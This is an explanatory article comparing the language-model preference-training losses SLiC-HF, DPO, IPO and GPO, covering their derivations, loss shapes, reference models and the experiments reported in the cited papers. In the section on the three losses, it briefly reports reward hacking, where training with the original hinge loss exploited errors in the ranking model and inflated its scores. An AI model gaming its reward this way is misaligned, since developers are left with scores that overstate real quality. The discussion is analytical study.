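# SLiC-HF and its relation to DPO, IPO and Generalized Preference Optimization

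## SLiC-HF and DPO as published in 2023

SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues at Google posted *SLiC-HF* on 17 May 2023, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University posted *Direct Preference Optimization* on 29 May. Until then, developers had mostly used reinforcement learning for this kind of training. Both methods replace it with a loss function that developers can minimise as in ordinary fine-tuning. Later work, in particular the Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) framework, places the two losses in one family with that of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO).

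### Preference pairs and RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. It does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer, log P(y|x), is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on example answers. This supervised fine-tuning produces the SFT model.

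A model that imitates examples can get only about as good as they are, and many of them come from the web and are mediocre. People can also compare two answers more reliably than they grade one. Preference training therefore uses preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt, one that a rater preferred (y⁺) and one that the rater rejected (y⁻).

The established way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r(x, y). To fit the scores to the pairs, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

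probability that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

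With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(P ‖ P_ref).

The expectation is over answers sampled from P, the model being trained. P_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log P(y|x) − log P_ref(y|x) over P's answers, so it measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on texts like those in its training data. Without the penalty, the language model can drift to texts where the reward model's score is unreliable, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

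Gradients do not pass through the sampling of discrete tokens, so developers usually maximise this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO requires a lot of memory and compute. The version that Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used for summarisation in 2020 involves four networks of equal size: the language model, the reward model, the reference model and a value network that predicts the reward from an unfinished text. The language model also has to generate new answers throughout training.

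### SLiC-HF

SLiC-HF adapts a method from *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022). The original method did not involve human preferences and was meant to fix a defect of supervised fine-tuning. Most datasets hold one target text per prompt, so the model gets no direct signal about how to rank the other texts it might write. One symptom is that beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step, often produces worse output when it keeps more of them.

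Their remedy, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), adds a training stage after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each training prompt, and each candidate is scored by its similarity to the target text, measured using the model's own internal representations. Further training then raises the probability of the more similar candidates relative to the less similar ones. The group saw it as an advantage that this needed no human feedback. They tried four losses, and the simplest, a hinge loss on pairs of candidates, did best. It improved the average ROUGE score (a measure of word overlap with the target) by 4.27% over the fine-tuned model on four summarisation datasets, compared with 3.47% to 3.63% for the other three losses.

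The 2023 paper keeps that hinge and changes the source of the ranking from similarity to human preference. For one preference pair the original SLiC-HF loss is

max(0, δ − log P(y⁺|x) + log P(y⁻|x)) − λ log P(y_ref|x).

The part inside the maximum depends on the raw gap, log P(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x). While the gap is smaller than the margin δ, training pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with equal strength however small or negative the gap is. Once the gap reaches δ, this part of the loss is zero and the pair no longer contributes to its gradient. Zhao and colleagues set the margin to 1.0 in log-probability, so the preferred answer must become about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. If the preferred summary has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one has −39.5, the gap is −0.5 and the hinge loss is 1.5.

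The remaining part, −λ log P(y_ref|x), is an ordinary fine-tuning loss with weight λ on a target text y_ref, which is either the example answer from the fine-tuning data or the best-ranked of the model's own candidates. This term is meant to keep the model near the SFT model, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Despite the subscript, it involves no reference model, so unlike the KL penalty it doesn't require a stored copy of the SFT weights.

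The 2023 paper relies on the 2022 experiments for its claim that the fine-tuning term, which takes fewer computing resources, works as well as a KL penalty. In those experiments, the gain over fine-tuning was 4.06% with the fine-tuning term and 4.09% with a KL penalty, and about 85% of the gain remained with neither. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless recommended a recipe with the KL penalty in 2022. The results are also weaker support than they look, because the 2022 ranking rewarded similarity to a target text, which itself keeps the model close to the fine-tuning data. Human preferences don't do this, so drift is a bigger danger in the 2023 setting than it was in the 2022 experiments.

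The name "SLiC-HF loss" is now sometimes used for a different loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives that name to a hinge loss on probabilities divided by those of a reference model, with no fine-tuning term. This is the normalised hinge loss that *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a variation on DPO. Other recent work keeps to the original loss. For example, *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the margin δ and the fine-tuning weight λ as SLiC's two hyperparameters.

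SLiC-HF has two variants, which get their pairs from different sources. SLiC-HF-direct uses the human preference pairs unchanged. It needs no additional model and takes little more work than fine-tuning, but the answers in the pairs may come from other models and be very different from what the SFT model would write.

SLiC-HF-sample-rank makes new preference pairs from the SFT model's own outputs. The SFT model generates 8 summaries for each prompt, and a second model, trained on the human pairs, ranks them. Zhao and colleagues tried two designs for the second model. A pointwise reward model takes one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", and its score is the probability of "Good". A pairwise ranking model takes two summaries and outputs "A" or "B"; a knockout tournament among the 8 candidates then takes 7 comparisons and yields 7 preference pairs. The pairwise design agreed with human raters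 on 73.23% of held-out pairs, and the pointwise design on 71.34%.

### The Reddit summarisation experiments

Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on one task, summarising Reddit posts. The data came from the 2020 OpenAI study and included about 117,000 training posts with reference summaries (the posters' own "TL;DR" lines) and 64,000 human preferences between summaries from various models. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters and used an 11-billion-parameter T5 as the ranking model. The main automatic measure was the share of posts for which the ranking model ranked the trained model's summary above the reference summary.

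| Training | Mean length in words | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 23.57 | 44.96% |
| More fine-tuning, on the preferred answers in the human pairs | 31.22 | 51.65% |
| More fine-tuning, on the best of 8 samples by the ranking model | 28.26 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.03 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, pointwise reward model | 38.44 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, pairwise ranking model | 37.96 | 86.21% |

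The results show most clearly that training on rejected answers helps. Fine-tuning on only the preferred answers in the human pairs raised the win rate by less than 7 points, while SLiC-HF-direct, which trained on both answers in the same pairs, raised it by 38 points.

Sample-rank clearly beat direct only when the pairwise ranking model labelled the pairs, and this lead is harder to interpret because a ranking model of the same design was also the judge. When the pointwise reward model labelled the pairs, sample-rank scored 0.5 points below direct if the fine-tuning term used the example answers, as in the table, and 0.6 points above it, at 83.52%, if the term used the best-ranked candidates. Stability is a better argument for sample-rank. Under direct, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off, and the group used the ranking model to pick the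 checkpoint that scored 82.92%. They suspected that the unfamiliar answers from other models in the human pairs were the cause. The fine-tuning term was active in that run but did not stop the summaries from getting longer.

Human raters broadly confirmed the ranking. They saw four summaries for each of 100 posts and chose the one from SLiC-HF-sample-rank 73% of the time, the reference summary 13% of the time, and those from the SFT model and the further fine-tuned model 5% of the time each.

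Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with RLHF less directly, using summaries that OpenAI had released from its 6-billion-parameter PPO model rather than running PPO themselves. Raters preferred the SLiC-HF summary in 66% of cases and the PPO summary in 34%. When SLiC-HF used the pointwise reward model instead of the ranking model, the split was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were also longer, at 36.9 words against 33.0 for PPO, and raters tend to favour longer summaries. Among summaries of similar length, the two systems performed about equally. The systems also differed in architecture, size and the model that supplied the preferences, so the result supports parity between two complete pipelines but provides little evidence about the loss function alone.

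The savings in computation are better supported. SLiC-HF needs only the language model in memory during training, while OpenAI's PPO set-up held four networks, so the weights take up a quarter of the space. Both pipelines generate on the order of a million answers. In SLiC-HF they all come from the fixed SFT model, so they can be generated in parallel before training starts, while PPO must update the model between rounds of sampling. Sample-rank still requires training and running a ranking model, which in this case was 14 times the size of the language model. The group reported that smaller ranking models did not train reliably.

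### DPO

Zhao and colleagues applied their existing loss for ranking texts to a new source of rankings. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective and looked for a way to optimize it without reinforcement learning. The two groups seem to have worked independently, since the DPO paper cites neither SLiC-HF nor the 2022 SLiC paper.

Take a prompt x and treat the reward r as given. The RLHF objective is then the average, over the trained model's answers, of r(x, y) − β log(P(y|x) / P_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the quantity to minimise becomes the average of

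log P(y|x) − log(P_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)).

The product in the second logarithm is not a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one. Apart from the constant log Z(x), the quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between P and this new distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the optimal model is

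P_opt(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal model keeps the reference model's probabilities but shifts them towards answers with high reward. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds relative to the other are e (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference model. This formula was known before DPO but was of little direct use, because computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible.

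Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(P_opt(y|x) / P_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

In this view, any language model together with a reference model defines a reward for which that language model is already the optimal solution to the RLHF problem. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The sum Z(x) is still in the expression, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. What is left is βρ, where

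ρ = (log P(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x)) − (log P_ref(y⁺|x) − log P_ref(y⁻|x)).

This is the reference-adjusted gap: the trained model's raw gap minus the reference model's.

It remains to put βρ into the Bradley-Terry model and choose P so that the raters' actual choices become as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

DPO's loss is the logistic loss used in logistic regression, and RLHF developers use the same loss to fit a reward model. DPO uses it to fit the language model directly, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It also has no separate KL penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint is implicit in the use of the reference model.

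At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so ρ is zero for every pair and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The gradient for each pair pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight proportional to σ(−βρ). This sigmoid factor starts at one half. It approaches 1 when the model favours the rejected answer much more than the reference model does, and approaches zero when it favours the preferred answer much more. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important because a version without it could make the model's output degenerate.

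Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They reported that it controlled sentiment better than PPO-based RLHF and improved the quality of answers on the other two tasks.

The derivation concerns the optimum, so it does not guarantee that every step that lowers the DPO loss also raises the reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this as a weakness of DPO. The paper also lists an advantage: the loss can use answers from any source, including other models.

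In the published DPO recipe, the reference model generates two answers to each prompt and people choose between them. Rafailov and colleagues expected that most users would prefer to reuse public preference data. If the SFT model that generated such a dataset is available, it serves as the reference model. If not, they advised first fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers and using that, so that the reference model at least resembles the one that generated the data.

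## What separates SLiC-HF from DPO: loss shape, reference model and source of the pairs

As published, SLiC-HF and DPO differ in the shape of the loss, the use of a reference model and the source of the preference pairs. Developers can change any one of these without changing the others. For example, in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (September 2023), Tianqi Liu, Yao Zhao and colleagues at Google tested three losses on pairs from three sources. Six of the paper's seven authors had also written the SLiC-HF paper.

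### Loss shape

The loss shapes are easiest to compare as functions of one number z, the gap multiplied by β. DPO uses the reference-adjusted gap ρ, while SLiC-HF uses the raw gap, with 1/δ in place of β because max(0, δ − gap) equals δ times max(0, 1 − gap/δ). The "push" in the table is the steepness of the loss at z, which determines how strongly a training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

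| z | Hinge loss | Hinge push | Logistic loss | Logistic push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The hinge loss has zero gradient once a pair passes the margin, while the gradient of DPO's logistic loss shrinks but never reaches zero, so a model can always lower its DPO loss a little by widening a gap that is already wide. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates each pair's influence, which is how much training on that pair changes the loss on held-out pairs. With a hinge loss, a pair past the margin has zero influence.

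A loss that never stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers can do harm, because the model can widen the gap without making the preferred answer more probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) showed in *3D-Properties* that as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the gradient with respect to the preferred answer's probability vanishes. In a toy model with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers, the preferred answers first gained probability and later lost it to answers that appeared in no pair. Part of this asymmetry comes from taking gradients with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, DPO's gradients for the two answers are equal in size, as are those of the hinge loss. Once the gap reaches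 δ in the original SLiC-HF loss, only the fine-tuning term still affects the model.

The practical difference between the two loss shapes depends on β. With β = 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues used, z does not reach 1 until the gap reaches 20. Up to that point, the gradients of both losses point in the same direction for every pair, but the hinge's gradient is two to four times as large. Adafactor, the optimizer in those experiments, rescales gradients by their recent size, which cancels much of that factor. The two shapes should therefore give similar models at this setting.

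Both loss shapes come from earlier work on ranking. *LiPO* (2024) traces the pairwise hinge loss to RankSVM, a 2002 method for ranking search results, and the pairwise logistic loss to a 2005 ranking paper by Burges and colleagues. Liu and colleagues described DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as "almost" a support vector machine, the classifier that uses the hinge loss. The match is inexact because SLiC-HF also has a fine-tuning term and uses a tournament to rank candidates.

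### Reference model

Liu and colleagues' normalised hinge loss, the exact hinge counterpart of DPO, uses the reference-adjusted gap and has no fine-tuning term:

max(0, 1 − βρ).

This hinge loss differs from DPO's loss only in shape. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "the SLiC loss" in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. If the name is used that way, SLiC is DPO with a hinge loss in place of the logistic loss.

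Two examples of preference pairs illustrate the effect of the replacement when β and δ are both 1. The reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability in the first pair and the lower probability in the second.

| | Reference model ranks the pair wrongly | Reference model ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model: log P(y⁺), log P(y⁻) | −42, −40 | −40, −42 |
| Reference model: log P(y⁺), log P(y⁻) | −43, −40 | −40, −42 |
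| Raw gap | −2 | 2 |
| Reference-adjusted gap ρ | 1 | 0 |
| Original hinge | 3 | 0 |
| Normalised hinge | 0 | 1 |
| DPO loss | 0.313 | 0.693 |

On the wrongly ranked pair, the trained model still gives the rejected answer about 7.4 times the probability of the preferred one. The original hinge loss therefore has its full gradient. The normalised hinge loss is already zero, because the model has improved on the reference model by the required amount. DPO still has a gradient, at about a quarter of its maximum size.

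On the correctly ranked pair, the trained model still matches the reference model. The raw gap of 2 exceeds the margin, so the original hinge loss is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The normalised hinge and DPO both widen the gap, and the normalised hinge stops only when the raw gap reaches 3.

The reference model changes which pairs the trained model learns from, and with a hinge loss this is its only effect. Its probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient and only move the point at which the gradient becomes zero, from a raw gap of 1/β to the reference model's own gap plus 1/β. In DPO, they change the gradient's size at every gap. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this weighting as how DPO anchors the trained model to the reference model.

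Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, examined the effect in the blog post *Continued musing on DPO*, using a hinge in which the reference model's gap has its own adjustable weight. If the weight is zero, the model learns from every pair that it ranks wrongly, and nothing keeps it near its starting point. If the weight is large, the model learns only from pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, since the hinge is zero for the others even while the trained model prefers the wrong answer. Cho called this a "weird way to regularize learning". He wanted the extra weight because two reference models can rank all answers identically while one has much more extreme probabilities, and standard DPO would treat them differently.

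In the losses people use, the normalised hinge starts at 1 for every pair and DPO's loss at 0.693, so at first the model learns from all pairs, whichever way the reference model ranks them. Cho concluded that there would be almost no learning and that DPO's loss would also be very close to zero, because his hinge leaves out the constant 1 and, with equal weights on the two gaps, is zero for every pair when training starts. His point applies to the end of training, when the normalised hinge can reach zero before the trained model ranks a pair correctly. This happens if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/β.

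DPO has no such cut-off, but it has trouble with the same pairs. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a DPO-trained model ranks a pair correctly exactly when its loss on the pair is at most log(1 + exp(−βc)). For the wrongly ranked pair in the table, c is 3, so the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.049 before the model ranks it correctly.

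In practice it rarely falls that far. Chen and colleagues trained three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on dialogues from Anthropic in which raters had picked the more helpful answer. In the run they describe in detail, which used Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening gaps that already had the right sign. Wrong pairs are also common. The untrained and fine-tuned models the group tested on these dialogues ranked only about 46% of pairs correctly.

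The original hinge keeps training the model on wrongly ranked pairs, but that does not necessarily make it better. Preferred answers are usually longer, and longer texts have lower total probability, so some of the reference models' errors reflect length. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, accuracy on the test pairs rose to about 50% to 53%. More importantly, correct rankings did not guarantee good output. The group trained Pythia with different weights on the reference model's gap, from zero to twice the standard value. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model stayed near its starting point, but farther away, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

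Too strong a pull towards the reference model can also hurt performance. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β, which sets the strength of this pull in DPO, for two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them on AlpacaEval2, an automatic test of instruction following. A weaker pull generally improved performance, up to a point. Chen and colleagues list SLiC-HF among the methods that remove the pull altogether. Its hinge loss does remove it, but its fine-tuning term is meant to serve the same purpose.

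### Source of the pairs

SLiC-HF usually makes its pairs from the SFT model's own outputs, while the DPO paper assumes most users will train on existing human pairs. Both losses work with pairs from either source, so this is a difference in the training recipe rather than the mathematics.

The source of the pairs matters because a loss on a fixed set of pairs compares only the answers in that set. Cho's *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* points out that the loss can fall without good answers becoming probable, since the model may give most of its probability to texts that nobody has compared. Cho prefers to draw pairs from the model as it trains, which requires new judgements throughout training.

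Liu and colleagues proposed something cheaper, which they call statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO). They argued that a loss meant to estimate P_opt, the optimal model in DPO's derivation, should use pairs drawn from it, and that developers can approximate such pairs before training starts:

1. Train a ranking model on the human pairs, and use its log-odds that an answer beats a baseline answer as the reward r.
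2. Generate 64 answers to each prompt with the SFT model.
3. Accept each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the answers not yet accepted, and repeat until there are 8.
4. Group the 8 answers into pairs and label them with the ranking model.

This β is separate from the one in the loss. At the group's setting of 0.5, an answer whose reward is 1 below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance in a given round. A β near zero keeps only the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends heavily on errors in the ranking model. A very large β is effectively ordinary sampling from the SFT model.

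### Three losses on three sources of pairs

Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with each combination of loss and source, on both TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task from the SLiC-HF paper, and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The ranking model was an 11-billion-parameter T5. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's answers that PaLM 2-L, a larger Google language model, judged better than those in the dataset.

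| Task and loss | Human pairs | SFT samples | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO loss | 67.72 | 69.02 | 71.86 |
| TL;DR, original hinge | 60.54 | 67.34 | 69.26 |
| TL;DR, normalised hinge | 66.63 | 68.46 | 70.84 |
| Dialogue, DPO loss | 24.01 | 39.56 | 40.98 |
| Dialogue, original hinge | 15.69 | 30.66 | 32.56 |
| Dialogue, normalised hinge | 22.89 | 35.96 | 38.58 |

Comparing DPO's loss with the normalised hinge isolates the effect of the loss's shape. DPO's loss scored higher in all six cases, by about 1 point on summaries and 1 to 4 points on dialogue. This order did not always hold when the group took models trained on Reddit preferences and tested them on news articles. There the normalised hinge led by 2.0 points with SFT samples and 2.5 with rejection sampling, but trailed by 3.5 with human pairs.

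The reference model made a larger difference. The normalised hinge beat the original hinge by 5 to 7 points on dialogue. On summaries it led by 6 points with human pairs but less than 2 with the other sources. The stopping points probably explain this pattern. Human pairs often contain answers from different models, so the SFT model may give the two answers very different probabilities. If it favours the rejected answer by 30 and the margin is 20, the original hinge stops only after the gap has moved by 50, while the normalised hinge stops after 20. Two samples from the SFT model tend to have more similar probabilities, which brings the stopping points closer together.

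On summaries, the original hinge did beat the other two losses on two other measures, with every source of pairs. These were the win rate according to the ranking model and the win rate according to a separate reward model, based on PaLM 2-S, that the group trained on the same preferences. With SFT samples, for example, the hinge led DPO's loss by 90.15% to 88.63% on the first and by 80.19% to 78.14% on the second. Liu and colleagues took the combination of high ranking-model scores and low PaLM 2-L scores as a sign of reward hacking, in which training exploits errors in the ranking model. The SLiC-HF paper's main automatic measure was also a win rate from such a ranking model, so it could not have revealed this problem, although the paper's human ratings could have.

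On dialogue, the source of the pairs mattered more than either feature of the loss. Replacing human pairs with SFT samples added 13 to 16 points with every loss, and rejection sampling added another 1 to 3. On summaries, SFT samples added less than 2 points for the two losses with a reference model and nearly 7 for the original hinge. A much larger ranking model also labeled the new pairs, so these gains do not come purely from the source of the answers.

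Human raters only partly agreed. They compared answers from three models, each trained with the same loss on pairs from a different source, and picked the best.

| Task and loss | Human pairs | SFT samples | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO loss | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| TL;DR, normalised hinge | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| Dialogue, DPO loss | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| Dialogue, normalised hinge | 13% | 22% | 33% |

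Raters clearly preferred rejection sampling on both tasks. On summaries, they chose the model trained on human pairs twice as often as the one trained on SFT samples, while PaLM 2-L ranked the two the other way. The evidence for SFT samples over human pairs is therefore solid only for dialogue. The near-identical results for the two losses are consistent with their small differences in shape, but raters never compared the two directly. Raters also saw no answers from the model trained with the original hinge loss, so the evidence that it performs poorly comes only from automatic judges. All three judges ranked it last on dialogue, but only PaLM 2-L did so on summaries.

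None of the nine combinations included SLiC-HF's fine-tuning term. Liu and colleagues left it out after it made no significant difference in a separate test on summaries, which used the original hinge and SFT samples. PaLM 2-L's win rate was 67.34% without the term and between 67.44% and 67.84% with weights from 0.5 to 500. The similar result at 500 is odd, because fine-tuning should outweigh the hinge at that setting if the weight multiplies the term as in the published formula. The experiment may have scaled the term differently. The test is also weak evidence about human pairs, where summaries kept getting longer in the 2023 experiments and an effective regularizer would be most useful.

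Another weakness of the comparison as a test of SLiC-HF is that all the losses used β = 0.05 by default. The group chose this value from three on the summarisation task. It gives the original hinge a margin of 20, whereas Zhao and colleagues had used 1.0. A margin of 1.0 would have stopped pushing the preferred and rejected responses apart much earlier and might have limited the reward hacking, so part of the original hinge's deficit may come from the choice of β rather than the missing reference model.

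The models were also small, even for 2023. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 11-billion-parameter model, but only with DPO's loss, so we don't know whether the gap between the hinge losses would persist at that size. SFT samples still beat human pairs by 14 points on dialogue, while on summaries all three sources were within 1 point of each other. Liu and colleagues were also promoting rejection sampling, which is a reason to be cautious about its lead. There is less reason to doubt the order of the losses, since their own earlier loss came last.

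Yan and colleagues, working outside Google, compared SLiC with DPO on mathematics problems, using Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters. They used the original SLiC loss with a margin of 5 and kept the fine-tuning term. The 33-billion-parameter model solved 25.7% of 2,000 problems fully correctly before preference training, 29.3% after SLiC and 29.9% after DPO. The 12-problem difference between SLiC and DPO is well within chance. On poem writing, DPO did better.

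The same study found that whether DPO helps can depend on the source of the pairs. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of the problems before training and 7.9% after DPO on pairs from a larger model in the same family, whose outputs resemble its own. When the preferred answers were the dataset's solutions and the rejected ones came from an unrelated, weaker model, the figure dropped to 3.2%. For the 33-billion-parameter model, both kinds of pairs raised the figure, to 29.9% and 28.6% respectively.

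## IPO and GPO: one family of convex losses

In October 2023, seven researchers at Google DeepMind wrote in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) that there was little theory behind DPO and SLiC-HF. They proposed a general objective that covers RLHF and DPO, explained how DPO can overfit, and derived IPO as a remedy. They cited SLiC-HF but did not derive its loss. Six of them then worked on GPO, which appeared in February 2024.

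### IPO

The general objective replaces the reward in RLHF with a function Ψ of the probability that raters prefer one answer to another:

average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − τ · KL(P ‖ P_ref).

Here y comes from the model being trained, y′ from whichever model produced the data, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, then Ψ turns the probability back into the score difference r(y) − r(y′). Averaged over y′, this is r(y) minus a constant, so the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

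Log-odds grow without limit as the preference probability p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. If one answer always wins, its log-odds are infinite and no finite KL penalty can offset them. The optimal model then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of τ.

People rarely agree unanimously on which answer is better, but their preferences often look unanimous in datasets because many pairs have only one judgement. Even with three raters per pair, an answer that 80% of people prefer wins all three votes about half the time. Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less because its reward model never reaches the infinite rewards needed to fit unanimous preferences exactly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, although developers can still stop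 training early.

IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss for one preference pair is

(ρ − 1/(2τ))².

The target 1/(2τ) comes from counting each pair twice, once in each order. The target for ρ is 1/τ in one order and zero in the other, so the total squared error is smallest halfway between them. With β = 2τ, the loss equals (βρ − 1)² up to a constant factor. Unlike DPO's loss, it increases when ρ exceeds the target.

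If a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and raters always prefer the first, then DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 100% for every τ. IPO's optimum gives it σ(0.5/τ), which is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1. The group also trained small models on three answers with a consistent ranking, using one comparison per pair of answers. DPO converged on always giving the top answer at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when τ was large. They did not test IPO on language models.

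### GPO

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats fitting a reward model as a classification problem, in which the model predicts which of two answers the rater chose. Any suitable classification loss f can fit the reward model. Replacing the reward difference with βρ, as in DPO's derivation, turns it into a loss for the language model, f(βρ). In 2023, Liu and colleagues had already treated DPO's loss and the normalised hinge this way.

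The table lists the six losses that the GPO paper discusses, with z = βρ. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Loss | f(z) | Method | Slope at 0 | Curvature at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | DPO | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | −1 | 0 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | −2 | 2 |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | new | −1 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | new | −2 | 2 |
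| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | new | −0.25 | 0.125 |

Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0, so the loss must slope downwards at zero. Since ρ starts at zero, this condition makes the first step widen the gap in favor of the preferred response. For a smooth convex loss, it also ensures that a classifier that can fit each pair separately would predict the response that most raters prefer.

The main theorem in the Generalized Preference Optimization paper shows that minimising f(βρ) directly has the same optimum as fitting a reward model with the loss f and then finding the optimal RLHF model for that reward. This holds because each reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, corresponds to exactly one language model. DPO's link with RLHF therefore does not depend on the logistic loss. The normalised hinge loss is linked to RLHF in the same way, through a reward model fitted like a support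 vector machine. However, the theorem concerns the global optimum, which training may not reach, and with unanimous preferences the logistic loss has no finite optimum.

Convexity matters less than the family's description suggests. The Savage loss is not convex, because it levels off for very negative z, although Tang and colleagues list it as convex. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later proved that losses of this kind can have a sound basis in theories of human choice without being convex, and showed that a given loss need not be tied to one model of choice.

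To see how the losses keep a model near its starting point, Tang and colleagues approximate f for small ρ with a Taylor expansion:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ².

The term in ρ falls as the gap widens, so it rewards agreement with the raters. The term in ρ² grows as the gap moves away from zero, so it pulls the model towards the reference model. Together they amount to an IPO loss with β multiplied by f″(0)/|f′(0)|. For the logistic loss this ratio is one half, so early in training DPO behaves like IPO with half the β.

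The expansion fails for the hinge loss, which is a straight line around zero. Its curvature there is zero, so the regularising term vanishes and, under the approximation, the gap widens without limit. The actual loss becomes flat at z = 1 and stops widening the gap, but an expansion around zero can't capture that kink.

The regularising term also differs from the KL penalty in RLHF. It averages ρ² over the dataset's pairs, whereas the KL penalty has the same gradient as this term would if the pairs were sampled from the model being trained. A model can therefore stay close to the reference model on the dataset's answers while moving away from it on others. In the group's summarisation runs, the two measures moved together when β was large, but less closely when β was small and the model moved far from its starting point.

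### What each loss learns from a divided vote

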